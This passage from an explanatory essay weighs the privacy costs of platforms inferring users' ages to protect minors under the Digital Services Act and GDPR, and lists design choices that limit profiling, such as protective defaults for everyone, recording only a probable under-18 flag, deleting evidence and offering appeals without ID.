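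### Protecting children without profiling everyone

A platform can't give teenagers extra protection unless it knows which users are teenagers, and many teenagers give a false date of birth. Inferring age instead means examining adults' accounts as well. It also creates a record of which accounts probably belong to children, which would be dangerous if someone who meant to harm them obtained it.

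Article 28 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give minors a high level of privacy and safety, but doesn't oblige them to process additional personal data to find out who is a minor. A platform that wants to infer age must therefore justify doing so under the GDPR.

Some protections don't require guessing a user's age. A platform could block messages from strangers and turn off night-time notifications for everyone by default, and let people change these settings. Adults would lose a little convenience, but nobody would have to prove their age. This wouldn't work for rules that teenagers must not be able to switch off, such as a ban on certain content.

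A platform enforcing age rules could record only whether someone is probably under 18, since it doesn't need to estimate their gender or exact age. It could delete the evidence after the check, keep the result from advertisers, and offer a way to appeal that doesn't require an identity document. It could also apply mild restrictions when the evidence is weak and require stronger evidence before locking anyone out.

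These safeguards make age inference by a platform easier to defend than the Dublin firm's lists, even if the platform and the firm use the same software. The conflict remains, because any method that hides an adult's age from the firm can also hide a child's age from the platform.
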